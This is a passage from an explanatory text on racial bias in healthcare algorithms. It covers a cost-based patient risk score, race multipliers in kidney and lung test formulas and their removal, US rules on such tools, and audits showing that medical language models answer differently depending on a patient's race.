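Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and again leaving out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

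The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

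Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7%. Unlike the simulation, this model used only information a hospital would have in advance, so its result is a more realistic guide to what a new label can do.

The hospital would have given up very little by using the illness model. The patients it selected accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those selected by the cost model. Care management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost was therefore a doubtful label even if the hospital's only goal was to save money. A model that predicted avoidable costs would have identified more of the spending that the programme could prevent, and more Black patients.

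### How little doctors corrected

After the study came out, UnitedHealth said the score was only one of many things hospitals should consider, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient (Fierce Healthcare, *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*). The audit had already tested whether doctors at this hospital made up for the score's bias.

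The patients who joined the programme made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a random draw that took the same proportion of patients at each level of the score. That group was 18.3% Black, and chance could easily explain the difference. When they instead chose the patients with the most predicted illness at each level, the Black share was 26.9%. So the hospital could have found many more sick Black patients without changing the score.

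The enrolled patients had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample, about the same as the 3.4% a random draw would have given. Choosing patients by predicted illness within each level of the score would have raised the share to 6.4%.

The doctors don't deserve all the blame for this. Eligibility also depended on a patient's clinic, insurance history and place of residence, and the simulations ignored such rules. Some doctors may have passed over the sickest patients because they thought the programme would help others more. The hospital also referred patients to their doctors only if they scored above the 55th percentile, so the doctors had no chance to consider anyone with a lower score.

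### How the developer reduced the disparity by 84%

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured people and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores.

The two sides then tried a new label together. They kept the same patients, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

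This is a large improvement for a change to one variable. But the 84% refers to illnesses in stored records, and it doesn't measure how many more Black patients would have received help or how much healthier they would have become. The new label still included cost. In 2019 the researchers were working with the developer, without pay, on a better version, which they hoped the developer would include in a future release.

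### A shared habit

The developer had understandable reasons for predicting cost. Hospitals bought the score partly to save money, and many had contracts that made them share the financial risk of expensive care. Cost was also convenient because, as Obermeyer pointed out in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it summarises many health needs in one number, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

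The industry also rewarded accurate cost predictions. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, compared ten of the most widely used tools, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. A developer who switched to predicting illness would probably have done worse in that comparison, as the illness model did on total cost in the audit. Dotan and Milli made a similar argument about ImageNet, that the choice of contest helped decide which methods looked best.

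The audit's findings can be explained without assuming that anyone was prejudiced. Obermeyer said in the Commonwealth Fund interview that the company's staff seemed to want to do the right thing and were keen to fix the problem. He added that the people who bought such tools were often deeply committed to social justice. This was only his impression, and he allowed that the staff might have been "really good actors".

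The developer could have built the new label earlier, since it did so by measuring chronic conditions in its existing national data, without changing the patients or inputs. This counts against the idea that the available data explains the original label better than habit does, even though the developers all worked with billing records.

Commercial interest explains more, but it doesn't explain why the developer chose total cost when avoidable cost was closer to what its customers could save. A convention that nobody had thought to question is a better explanation. This is still an inference from the finished product, because nobody observed this team choosing the label, as one of the researchers did at CarCorp.

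If the fault was a habit, it may not have been AI researchers' habit. Actuaries and insurers had their own reasons to predict spending. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the product was a rules-based system, not AI. The audit is therefore good evidence that a professional convention can put inequality into a system, but weaker evidence about the culture of AI researchers.

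It also complicates Harding's picture of an assumption that nobody in a field can see. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. They had published this, but the criticism had no uptake, in Longino's terms, because it had not changed what developers chose to predict.

### Is illness the right measure?

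The audit compared the score with how ill people were, but the sickest patients may not gain the most from extra care. Suppose the programme would reduce one patient's chance of an emergency admission this year from 60% to 55%, and another's from 40% to 20%. The first patient has six chronic illnesses and the second has three, so a model that predicts illness would rank the first higher. Yet the programme would prevent 5 admissions among 100 people like the first and 20 among 100 like the second.

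A hospital could learn who benefits by offering places at random to some eligible patients and comparing the results. Obermeyer has since argued for this kind of evidence. In 2023 he was preparing a randomised trial of a different algorithm, which helps emergency doctors recognise heart attacks, and he thought tools this consequential should meet the standard we expect of drugs.

The objection matters more for designing a new score than for judging the old one. Anyone defending the old score would have to argue that Black patients benefit less from the programme than White patients who are less ill. That is possible, but cost would be an odd way to detect that difference.

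Recorded illness also depends on access to doctors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes but no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Differences in insurance can't have caused such a gap in the audit, but other barriers to care could have. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that Black patients tend to visit primary care doctors less often than White patients in the same health. The paper's model, trained to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, underestimated the risk of diabetes for every group once blood tests were taken into account, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

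If doctors had missed more illness among the Black patients in the audit, the true gap at the 97th percentile would be larger than 26.3%. That would strengthen the finding, but the remedy would work less well, because a model trained on recorded conditions would still underestimate the needs of people whose illnesses nobody had recorded. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health organisations by some of the same researchers, acknowledges this problem, pointing out that a patient has to turn up to get a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading. It recommends checking a score against several measures of health, since each has different gaps.

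One organisation the researchers worked with had found a practical way to reduce the problem. It wanted to help people with diabetes control their blood sugar, but the usual approach would have treated untested people as healthy. So it trained a model only on people who had been tested, applied it to everyone else, and planned to send home testing kits to those with the highest predicted risk. Early results suggested that the model was finding many people of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

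Other researchers have re-examined the case using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released, which imitates the confidential records. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that the relationship between cost and illness differed noticeably between people in the programme and people outside it, as one would expect, since the programme changes what care people get. The paper concludes that the original finding about race probably stands.

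*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) finds that when cost is the only label available to a developer, leaving out some inputs can make a score both fairer and better at finding people with serious health needs. For example, if one of two equally ill patients lives far from the hospital and so spends less on care, adding distance to the inputs would improve the prediction of cost but lower that patient's ranking.

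### Does one hospital represent the industry?

Burghard raised another objection, asking whether the problem lay in the tool "or how the tool was used". The audit covered one academic medical centre, and she said good practice was to combine several kinds of information when choosing patients.

Her point applies best to the findings about doctors. Another hospital might show doctors more of the list, or give them better information about each patient. The point applies much less to the score, because the developer found the same disparity among nearly 3.7 million people across the country.

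Obermeyer said in 2023 that he and his colleagues had also worked with several insurers, some of them public, that used similar tools. He said the tools that predicted cost "were all biased", but he gave no figures. The insurers were not a random sample, because they had often contacted the team out of worry about their algorithms. He first said that the fixes had worked in those settings too, then qualified this by adding that it was what the team would expect.

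### What changed after 2019

The day after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", the Star Tribune reported. The researchers had found that the model predicted cost accurately, but they objected to using cost as a measure of patients' health needs.

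By 2021, Obermeyer and his colleagues had worked with dozens of health organisations, and the most common cause of bias they had found was the wrong choice of label. Emergency departments had a version of this problem. Nurses there commonly sort patients with an index that depends partly on how many tests and treatments each person is likely to need, but hospitals give different amounts of care to equally urgent patients of different races. Doctors and nurses at one academic medical centre listed the dangerous conditions they least wanted to miss, and Obermeyer and his colleagues found that the index caught these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

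The researchers also found that organisations often did not know which algorithms they were using. They suggested listing the algorithms, checking how well each one worked for different groups, and putting someone in charge. According to Obermeyer, every organisation said, in effect, that this sounded like a lot of work.

Predicting cost remains common. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 study of Medicaid patients, found that an established payment model predicted too little spending for Black patients and too much for White patients. Unlike Impact Pro, the model was biased even in predicting cost. A more accurate model reduced this bias.

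Some researchers still deliberately choose to predict cost. In *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management*, de Ruijter, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) built models in the Netherlands to find patients whose costs would stay high. They recommend combining such predictions with a clinical assessment of need. This is more cautious than relying on cost alone, though the American audit gives some reason to check whether clinicians change which patients are chosen.

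Predicting cost is easier to justify when the purpose is to pay for care, because insurers need enough money to cover their members' care. Medicare pays private insurers more for members it expects to cost more, and Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* explains that Medicare estimates those costs with a formula trained on past spending. But if a group has received too little care in the past, the formula may set payments too low to cover the care that group needs.

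Developers now have better ways to check a label before they build an algorithm. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presented a method called AEquity and tested it on data from the 2019 audit. With records from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, AEquity could identify cost as a biased label and help select a fairer one from the three that Obermeyer and colleagues tried. People still have to propose alternative labels and collect the data for them.

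In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a June podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF, Obermeyer discussed how far the industry had come since his study. By then, other researchers had reused his data to study how to choose labels, how the errors in a cost label vary between patients, and which inputs to leave out. A public count of how many hospitals had changed what their scores predict would better measure the audit's effect on patients.

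## What happened when medicine wrote race into its formulas?

The patient-risk score disadvantaged Black patients even though it left out race. In kidney tests, by contrast, American laboratories spent about twenty years multiplying a Black patient's result by a fixed number, so the same blood sample suggested healthier kidneys if it came from a Black person. Researchers got the number by fitting an equation to past measurements, much as developers fit a predictive model. The equation isn't AI, and a doctor could work it out on a pocket calculator, but the multiplier made the medical profession's belief about race explicit.

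### Where the number came from

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the millilitres of blood plasma the kidneys filter in a minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult usually has a rate above 90. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive because a hospital has to infuse a tracer and collect timed samples of blood and urine. Laboratories therefore estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that an ordinary blood test can detect. Weak kidneys let creatinine build up, so a high level usually means a low GFR. But muscular people and people who eat a lot of protein also have more creatinine. The formulas for estimated GFR (eGFR) use age and sex to account for some of these differences.

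An early formula, from 1976, relied on 249 men in Canadian hospitals, and its authors did not describe their race. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023), in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, trace what came next. In 1999, Andrew Levey and colleagues used data from a trial of diets and blood pressure treatment, the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, which had measured GFR directly in 1,628 people with kidney disease. They fitted an equation to 1,070 of these people and tested it on the other 558. Black participants had higher creatinine than White participants with the same measured GFR, age and sex, so the researchers added a multiplier for them. The National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* gives a later version, with creatinine in milligrams per decilitre:

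eGFR = 175 × creatinine^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black).

In 2009, researchers pooled ten studies, including the MDRD trial, and put the multiplier at 1.159. In their data, Black participants' measured GFR averaged 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex.

The number therefore came from measurements. The researchers' assumptions are easier to see in the racial categories. Staff on the MDRD trial had assigned each participant's race themselves, probably by looking at skin colour. In the analysis, the researchers counted 87 Hispanic people, 17 Asian people and 23 "others" as White.

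### The muscle explanation

Levey and colleagues supported the multiplier by citing earlier research reporting that "black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Mohottige and colleagues object that this research used convenience samples and unvalidated ways of measuring muscle. One of the studies they point to measured children.

Later evidence is mixed. Williams (2023) defends the explanation in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. He cites a national survey in which Black Americans had on average 11% more muscle than White Americans, and a small French study in which muscle size on scans accounted for nearly all the difference in creatinine. But *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* describes a study of dialysis patients in which the difference persisted after researchers adjusted for body composition.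 Asian patients in that study had almost as much creatinine as Black patients, yet the standard American formulas had no multiplier for Asian people.

Genes may explain part of the difference. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to gene variants that are more common in people of African ancestry. If this is right, race is a crude substitute for the variants, because many Black people won't carry them.

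Williams is right that Levey and colleagues did not derive the multiplier from muscle mass. They found a pattern and then offered muscle as the explanation, so disproving the explanation would not disprove the pattern. But the explanation made a pattern among some American patients sound like a fact about Black bodies everywhere. Mohottige and colleagues report that formulas with the multiplier did badly in Ghana and South Africa, and substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living in Europe. Williams replies that Ghanaians and South Africans have less muscle on average than Black Americans. This supports the multiplier in the United States, but it also implies that "Black" was the wrong category for a formula used worldwide.

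Doctors had reasonable grounds for accepting the equation in 1999. American Family Physician (1999) reported that including age, sex and ethnicity had made the estimates more accurate. The equation also seemed fairer, because the trial behind it had included women and Black patients. It later did better than the 1976 formula in a separate group of Black patients.

### What a multiplier does at a cut-off

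An American adult who isn't on dialysis starts to gain waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR is 20 or lower. A White patient whose estimate is 18 before any adjustment for race qualifies. For a Black patient with the same unadjusted estimate, the laboratory multiplies 18 by 1.159 and reports 20.9, which is too high to qualify. The adjustment has the same effect at the other thresholds that guide kidney care.

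| Estimate without the multiplier | Estimate with it | Threshold | What the Black patient misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63.7 | Below 60 | Tests and treatment for kidney disease |
| 28 | 32.5 | Below 30 | Referral to a kidney specialist |
| 18 | 20.9 | 20 or below | Waiting time for a transplant |

A Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to 17.3 before the reported figure reached 20. At a decline of 2 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 took more than 16 months. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick and colleagues examined the records of 1,658 Black patients and found that they would have reached the cut-off 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier.

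Starting dialysis also starts a patient's waiting-time clock, whatever their estimated kidney function. The multiplier therefore did the most harm to people who might have built up priority, or even received a kidney, before they needed dialysis.

A counterfactual swap would have exposed this immediately, because changing "Black" to "White" turns 20.9 into 18. Researchers had also fitted the formula to measured kidney function, a much better label than the one used for the patient-risk score. But neither an audit of the inputs nor a better label could show whether the formula should include the multiplier.

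### How critics removed it

Medical students were among the first to object. *Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* explains that their courses taught them to adjust kidney and lung results for race, and notes that the muscle explanation came without physiological evidence. Williams, who regrets the outcome, also says students and activists started the debate. *Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* describes how doctors and community groups then campaigned at several institutions. A congressional committee also took up the question.

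The critics pointed out that Black Americans are over three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, yet the formula made their kidneys look healthier. This contrast is a good reason to check the multiplier, but it doesn't prove it wrong, because a group can have more kidney disease and also produce more creatinine. The critics made a stronger point when they asked which result a laboratory should report for a patient with one Black parent. The formula allowed only two results, which differed by 15.9%.

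From September 2020 to June 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard from patients and trainees as well as specialists. It recommended a new equation, which researchers had fitted to everyone's data without using race. It also urged doctors to use cystatin C more, another substance in the blood, whose level depends less on muscle.

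The profession's usual checks had all supported the multiplier. Levey and colleagues had tested their equation on patients whose data they had not used to build it, a national survey had also found higher creatinine in Black Americans, and the larger 2009 study had produced a similar number. But each team had sorted people into the same categories, so none of their checks could show that the categories were a mistake. This is the situation Harding described. People with less standing in the field questioned the assumption, and specialists changed their practice in response, as Longino's conditions for criticism require.

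Williams found that those conditions may have failed on the other side. He read fifty articles calling for the removal of race and found no published rebuttal of their specific arguments. Perhaps there was little to say in reply, but specialists with doubts may also have kept quiet, which would mean the debate was less open than it looked.

### Which way the new equation errs

Williams's strongest evidence is about accuracy. The table gives the average of estimated minus measured GFR, so a positive number means the equation overestimated kidney function.

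| | 2009 equation, with race | 2021 equation, without race |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +3.7 | −3.6 |
| Everyone else | +0.5 | +3.9 |

The average error for Black patients is about as large as before but in the opposite direction, and the average error for everyone else has grown. The gap between the two groups has widened from 3.2 to 7.5. Someone who wanted the smallest average error in each group would choose separate equations, as Williams does. He argues that race improves the prediction whether it is a biological fact or a social one, and that age and sex are imperfect stand-ins too.

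Averages over all patients can mislead, however, because an error of 4 points makes no difference to someone whose GFR is 100. Zelnick and colleagues looked at Black patients whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45, the range in which doctors make many of the important decisions. The 2009 equation overestimated their GFR by an average of 3.1 with the multiplier and underestimated it by 1.7 without it, so leaving race out was more accurate for these patients.

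Elsewhere the choice depends on which mistake is worse, as Rudner would have expected. Overestimating kidney function delays treatment, while underestimating it gives people a diagnosis they may not need. Williams cites a projection that under the 2021 equation, 434,000 more Black adults would receive a diagnosis of kidney disease and another 584,000 would move to a more serious stage. It also projects that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis and 4.59 million would move to a milder stage. Some of those people presumably do have kidney disease and will now get help later, a drawback that supporters of the change rarely discuss at length.

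The 2021 equation raised estimates for people who are not Black because it fits one formula to everybody. Deleting the race multiplier from the 2009 equation would have left those estimates unchanged, and the European federation of clinical laboratories did roughly this, according to *CYSTATIN C*. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that deleting the multiplier would also have classed 981,038 more Black Americans as having chronic kidney disease.

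Measuring cystatin C along with creatinine may avoid most of the dispute. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, which combines earlier studies, found that equations using both substances had the same average error of 1.8 in Black and non-Black participants, though the figure for Black participants was very uncertain. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), which followed people in England with moderate kidney disease, found no sign that equations containing cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group, whereas the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black people than for White people. Race had therefore added some information to the formulas, but a second blood test could supply much of it.

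### Giving back lost waiting time

Changing the equation did not help people who had already lost years of waiting time. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, required race-neutral estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found no large change in the make-up of the waiting list over the following year. Black patients' share of transplants rose only from 28.5% to 29.5%.

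On 5 January 2023, the network also gave every kidney transplant programme a year to look through the old records of its Black candidates, recalculate their kidney function estimates without race, and backdate their waiting time to when they should have qualified. The network still requires this for newly listed patients.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the policy in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, using records of 181,314 transplant candidates. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives their main results. By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credit, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then declined slowly, at the same pace as the rate for other candidates.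 Of those who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

Nobody could assign such a policy at random, so something else in early 2023 might have contributed to the jump. Candidates of other races are a useful comparison because most other changes to the transplant system would have affected them too. Their rate did not change significantly.

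Boulware, who had argued for removing race from the formula, wrote in a commentary on the study that the findings suggest no harm to other groups. This is plausible but not certain, because donated kidneys are scarce and Black patients' gain could have been other patients' loss. There were about 2.2 other candidates for every Black candidate, so if every extra kidney had come from them, their transplant rate would have dropped by only about 2.4 per 1,000. The confidence interval for the change in their rate runs from a drop of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so a complete transfer is unlikely, but a smaller loss is possible.

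Many Black candidates got no waiting time back. In the first year, programmes adjusted 32% of Black candidates' listings, according to an analysis by a researcher named Schold, described by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. Some people had no early estimate to correct because they learned of their kidney disease only when their kidneys failed. Others lacked the old laboratory results they needed to prove their case. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that this was true of 104 of 274 eligible patients at one centre, while 109 got waiting time back. A remedy that relies on medical records gives the least help to people who rarely saw doctors, and the patient-risk score underestimated their needs for much the same reason.

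### Drug doses, donors and trials

Kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so doctors also use eGFR to decide doses. Defenders of the multiplier warned that lower estimates could leave Black cancer patients with too little chemotherapy, exclude Black volunteers from drug trials, and deny people with diabetes the common drug metformin. *A Working Framework to Address Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion*, a paper on medical education, also mentions possible harm to Black patients with both diabetes and kidney disease.

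Pharmacy Times (2026) gives the opposite warning. If an estimate is too high, a pharmacist may approve a dangerous dose of a drug that the kidneys can't clear fast enough. Both warnings are reasonable, and which one applies depends on the drug and on whether the estimate is wrong for that patient. But both are mostly deduced from thresholds, and a count of patients who did worse after a dose change would be much better evidence.

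Kidney donors need a high GFR, the reverse of the rule for transplant patients. If a centre requires at least 90, a Black volunteer with an unadjusted estimate of 80 would have passed with the race multiplier, which raised the estimate to 92.7, but fails without it. Donors are often relatives, so removing race from the formula could move a patient up the waiting list but rule out her brother as a donor. The centre can avoid ruling him out on an estimate alone by measuring his GFR directly, which is worth the expense before removing a kidney.

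Neither an overestimate nor an underestimate of eGFR can help Black patients in all these decisions, just as no single standard of proof suited every use of Jeffrey's polio vaccine. The best remedy is a more accurate estimate, with a direct measurement of kidney function when a patient is close to a decision threshold.

Including race in a formula did not always make Black patients look healthier. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* lists a heart-disease calculator that estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors. That could lead doctors to prescribe them more statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. A newer alternative, PREVENT, leaves race out. Undark's opinion piece *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) describes it as highly accurate.

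### Lungs

In a lung test called spirometry, a patient blows into a machine as hard as possible, and software compares the volume of air with the volume predicted for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For decades the software also used race, and the predicted volume was lower for Black people.

Suppose a man blows out 3.0 litres, and the software's normal value is 3.8 litres for a White man of his age and height but 3.3 for a Black man. His result is 79% of normal if he is White and 91% if he is Black. A doctor who counts anything below 80% as impaired would diagnose a problem only if he is White.

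The idea is much older than the kidney multiplier. The historian Lundy Braun has traced it to the slave-owning South, where the physician Samuel Cartwright used a spirometer to argue that Black people had inferior lungs.

The lung adjustment is harder to defend than the kidney multiplier. Levey and colleagues compared creatinine with a direct measurement of kidney function, but lung researchers took the average volume among apparently healthy Black people and called it normal for them. If polluted air or poor childhood nutrition had lowered that average, the adjustment would have hidden the damage by building it into the standard.

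Removing race from lung-test formulas has large consequences outside the clinic, because the tests help decide who gets disability payments and who may do certain jobs. In a 2024 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, James Diao and colleagues estimated that a race-neutral standard might raise yearly disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion and lower payments to White veterans by about $0.5 billion. The change could also affect whether 2.28 million Americans meet the lung requirements for certain jobs. For example, a Black applicant to a fire service might fail a test he would previously have passed, even though his lung function was the same.

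Diao and colleagues also compared how well the old and new standards predicted symptoms, illness and death, and found hardly any difference. This weakens the argument that race carries useful information about lungs. The finding doesn't help the firefighter, but his problem is partly the fire service's cut-off. An employer needs to know whether an applicant can do the work, and it can test that.

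Hospitals have been slower to change their lung tests. A coalition in New York City reports that it successfully pressed the American Thoracic Society, the main professional body for lung doctors, for new advice on dropping race-based standards. Eight of the coalition's institutions chose to work on lung tests, but the Digital Medicine Society found that five were still planning the change in 2024. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia have already dropped race from four tools, including those for kidneys and lungs, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*.

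The New York institutions also looked at a calculator that estimates the chance of a safe vaginal birth after a caesarean. They found that doctors hardly used it, but race often influenced their advice to patients anyway. Deleting a variable from a formula doesn't remove the underlying belief from people's minds, or from the textbooks and web pages that language models learn from.

### American rules in 2026

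KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. The California Health Care Foundation thinks other such tools persist because doctors, software vendors, professional societies and insurers share responsibility for them, and nobody is clearly in charge of removing them.

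Federal law gives health care providers some of that responsibility. A 2024 regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bars the organisations it covers from discriminating through the tools they use to guide care. They must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the regulation applies to paper flowcharts as well as software. A hospital is responsible for how it uses a tool even if an outside company built it. Some organisations asked the government to make developers share the liability, but it refused, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

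A hospital that followed these instructions would quickly find the kidney multiplier. It should also find the patient-risk score, which used age and sex, but the inputs would not reveal the score's racial bias. The general ban on discrimination might still apply, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that disadvantage a group unintentionally, as the score did.

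In December 2025, the federal health department also proposed dropping a separate transparency requirement. It required companies that sell certified medical-record software to tell hospitals how the software's predictive tools work, including whether they use race. Without these disclosures, a hospital may have to ask each vendor what is in a formula before it can check for race.

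## Do language models treat patients alike?

In the summer of 2023, Jesutofunmi Omiye and colleagues put nine questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude on subjects where medicine has held false beliefs about race, such as kidneys, lungs, skin and pain. They asked each question five times, and doctors checked the answers. Some answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 used race to estimate kidney function and justified it by Black people's supposedly greater muscle mass, although American kidney specialists had recommended a formula without race two years earlier. One GPT-4 answer put normal lung function 10–15% lower for Black people. All four chatbots described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist.

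They did better on the most notorious topics. All four correctly denied that White people have larger brains, perhaps because human raters had corrected such answers during training. The mistakes were also inconsistent, so a chatbot might use race in one answer and leave it out of the next. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, in which testers looked for bad answers from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, also reports racial bias in an answer about kidney function.

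Newer chatbots word their answers more carefully. *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3, with questions about childhood obesity. Two doctors rated 126 answers to questions that didn't mention race and found no stigmatising language. The researchers then described two ten-year-olds, one Black and one White, said they were otherwise equal, and asked which child had the higher risk. They did this for six topics, such as diet and sleep. When both children also had the same risk factor, Gemini and DeepSeek picked the Black child on all six topics, four other chatbots did so on four or five, and ChatGPT called the risks equal every time.

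These answers have some basis, because obesity is more common among Black children in the United States. But much of that difference comes from conditions such as income and access to good food, which the question told the chatbots to treat as equal ("everything else equal"). Asking "which child?" also encourages the chatbot to choose one. The chatbots had learned to avoid offensive language, but most still used race to predict risk.

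A doctor is more likely to give a chatbot a patient's case that mentions race in passing and ask what to do than to ask it to compare two races. Most audits of medical language models therefore now use counterfactual swaps, which change a detail such as race and keep the rest of the case the same.

### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The largest of these audits appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues, the models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care or invasive treatment, in ways that clinical reasoning didn't support. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the research institution's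 own account, adds that some models also recommended mental health evaluations because of the patient's background. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

The results for income resemble American health care, in which people with money get more tests, but the results for race don't, because Black patients have historically received too little care. The models therefore didn't simply favour the privileged or the disadvantaged. A poor patient, for example, might be more likely to get a psychiatric evaluation and less likely to get a scan.

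Some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in gastroenterology. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 cases of digestive illness, each written in 34 versions, one of which gave no background. The researchers asked the models whether the patient had a functional bowel disorder (one without visible damage), needed more tests, needed an endoscopy, or should see a mental health professional.

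The differences were mainly in the mental health question. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for a homeless Black patient as for one with no stated background, 1.50 times as high for a Black transgender woman, and 1.49 times as high for a low-income patient. If a model referred 20% of patients with no stated background, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean it referred 29% of homeless Black patients.

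A referral like this can help someone under severe stress, which can make bowel symptoms worse, but it can also be a way to dismiss a stomach complaint. The audit can't show which is more common, because the patients were invented and nobody can check what they needed. Another language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the cases. Two senior gastroenterologists checked them, but they may still reflect how o1 portrays a typical patient.

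### One added word

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, took records of 120 real emergency visits and added one word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". They asked five models to assign each patient a triage level, which decides who sees a doctor first. The scale runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). They ran the cases repeatedly, giving 1,440 Black–White comparisons for each model.

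| Model | Comparisons in which triage changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Net shift towards the Black version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 7.0% |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 6.1% |
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 2.6% |

The last column subtracts the White-favouring changes from the Black-favouring ones. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes answers vary between runs, so some triage levels would have changed even if the word had stayed the same. These random changes should go equally often in both directions and cancel out in the subtraction. The remaining shift is about one comparison in twenty across the five models.

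That effect is small compared with the models' other errors. On the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the models matched it only 35–44% of the time. They were about equally accurate for the Black and White versions, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the shift.

Lee, Shang and colleagues found larger but less regular differences in older commercial models (*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, 2026). They took records from the same hospital database and gave each patient every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, which produced 2,280 versions. For identical symptoms, GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and White men 3.05.

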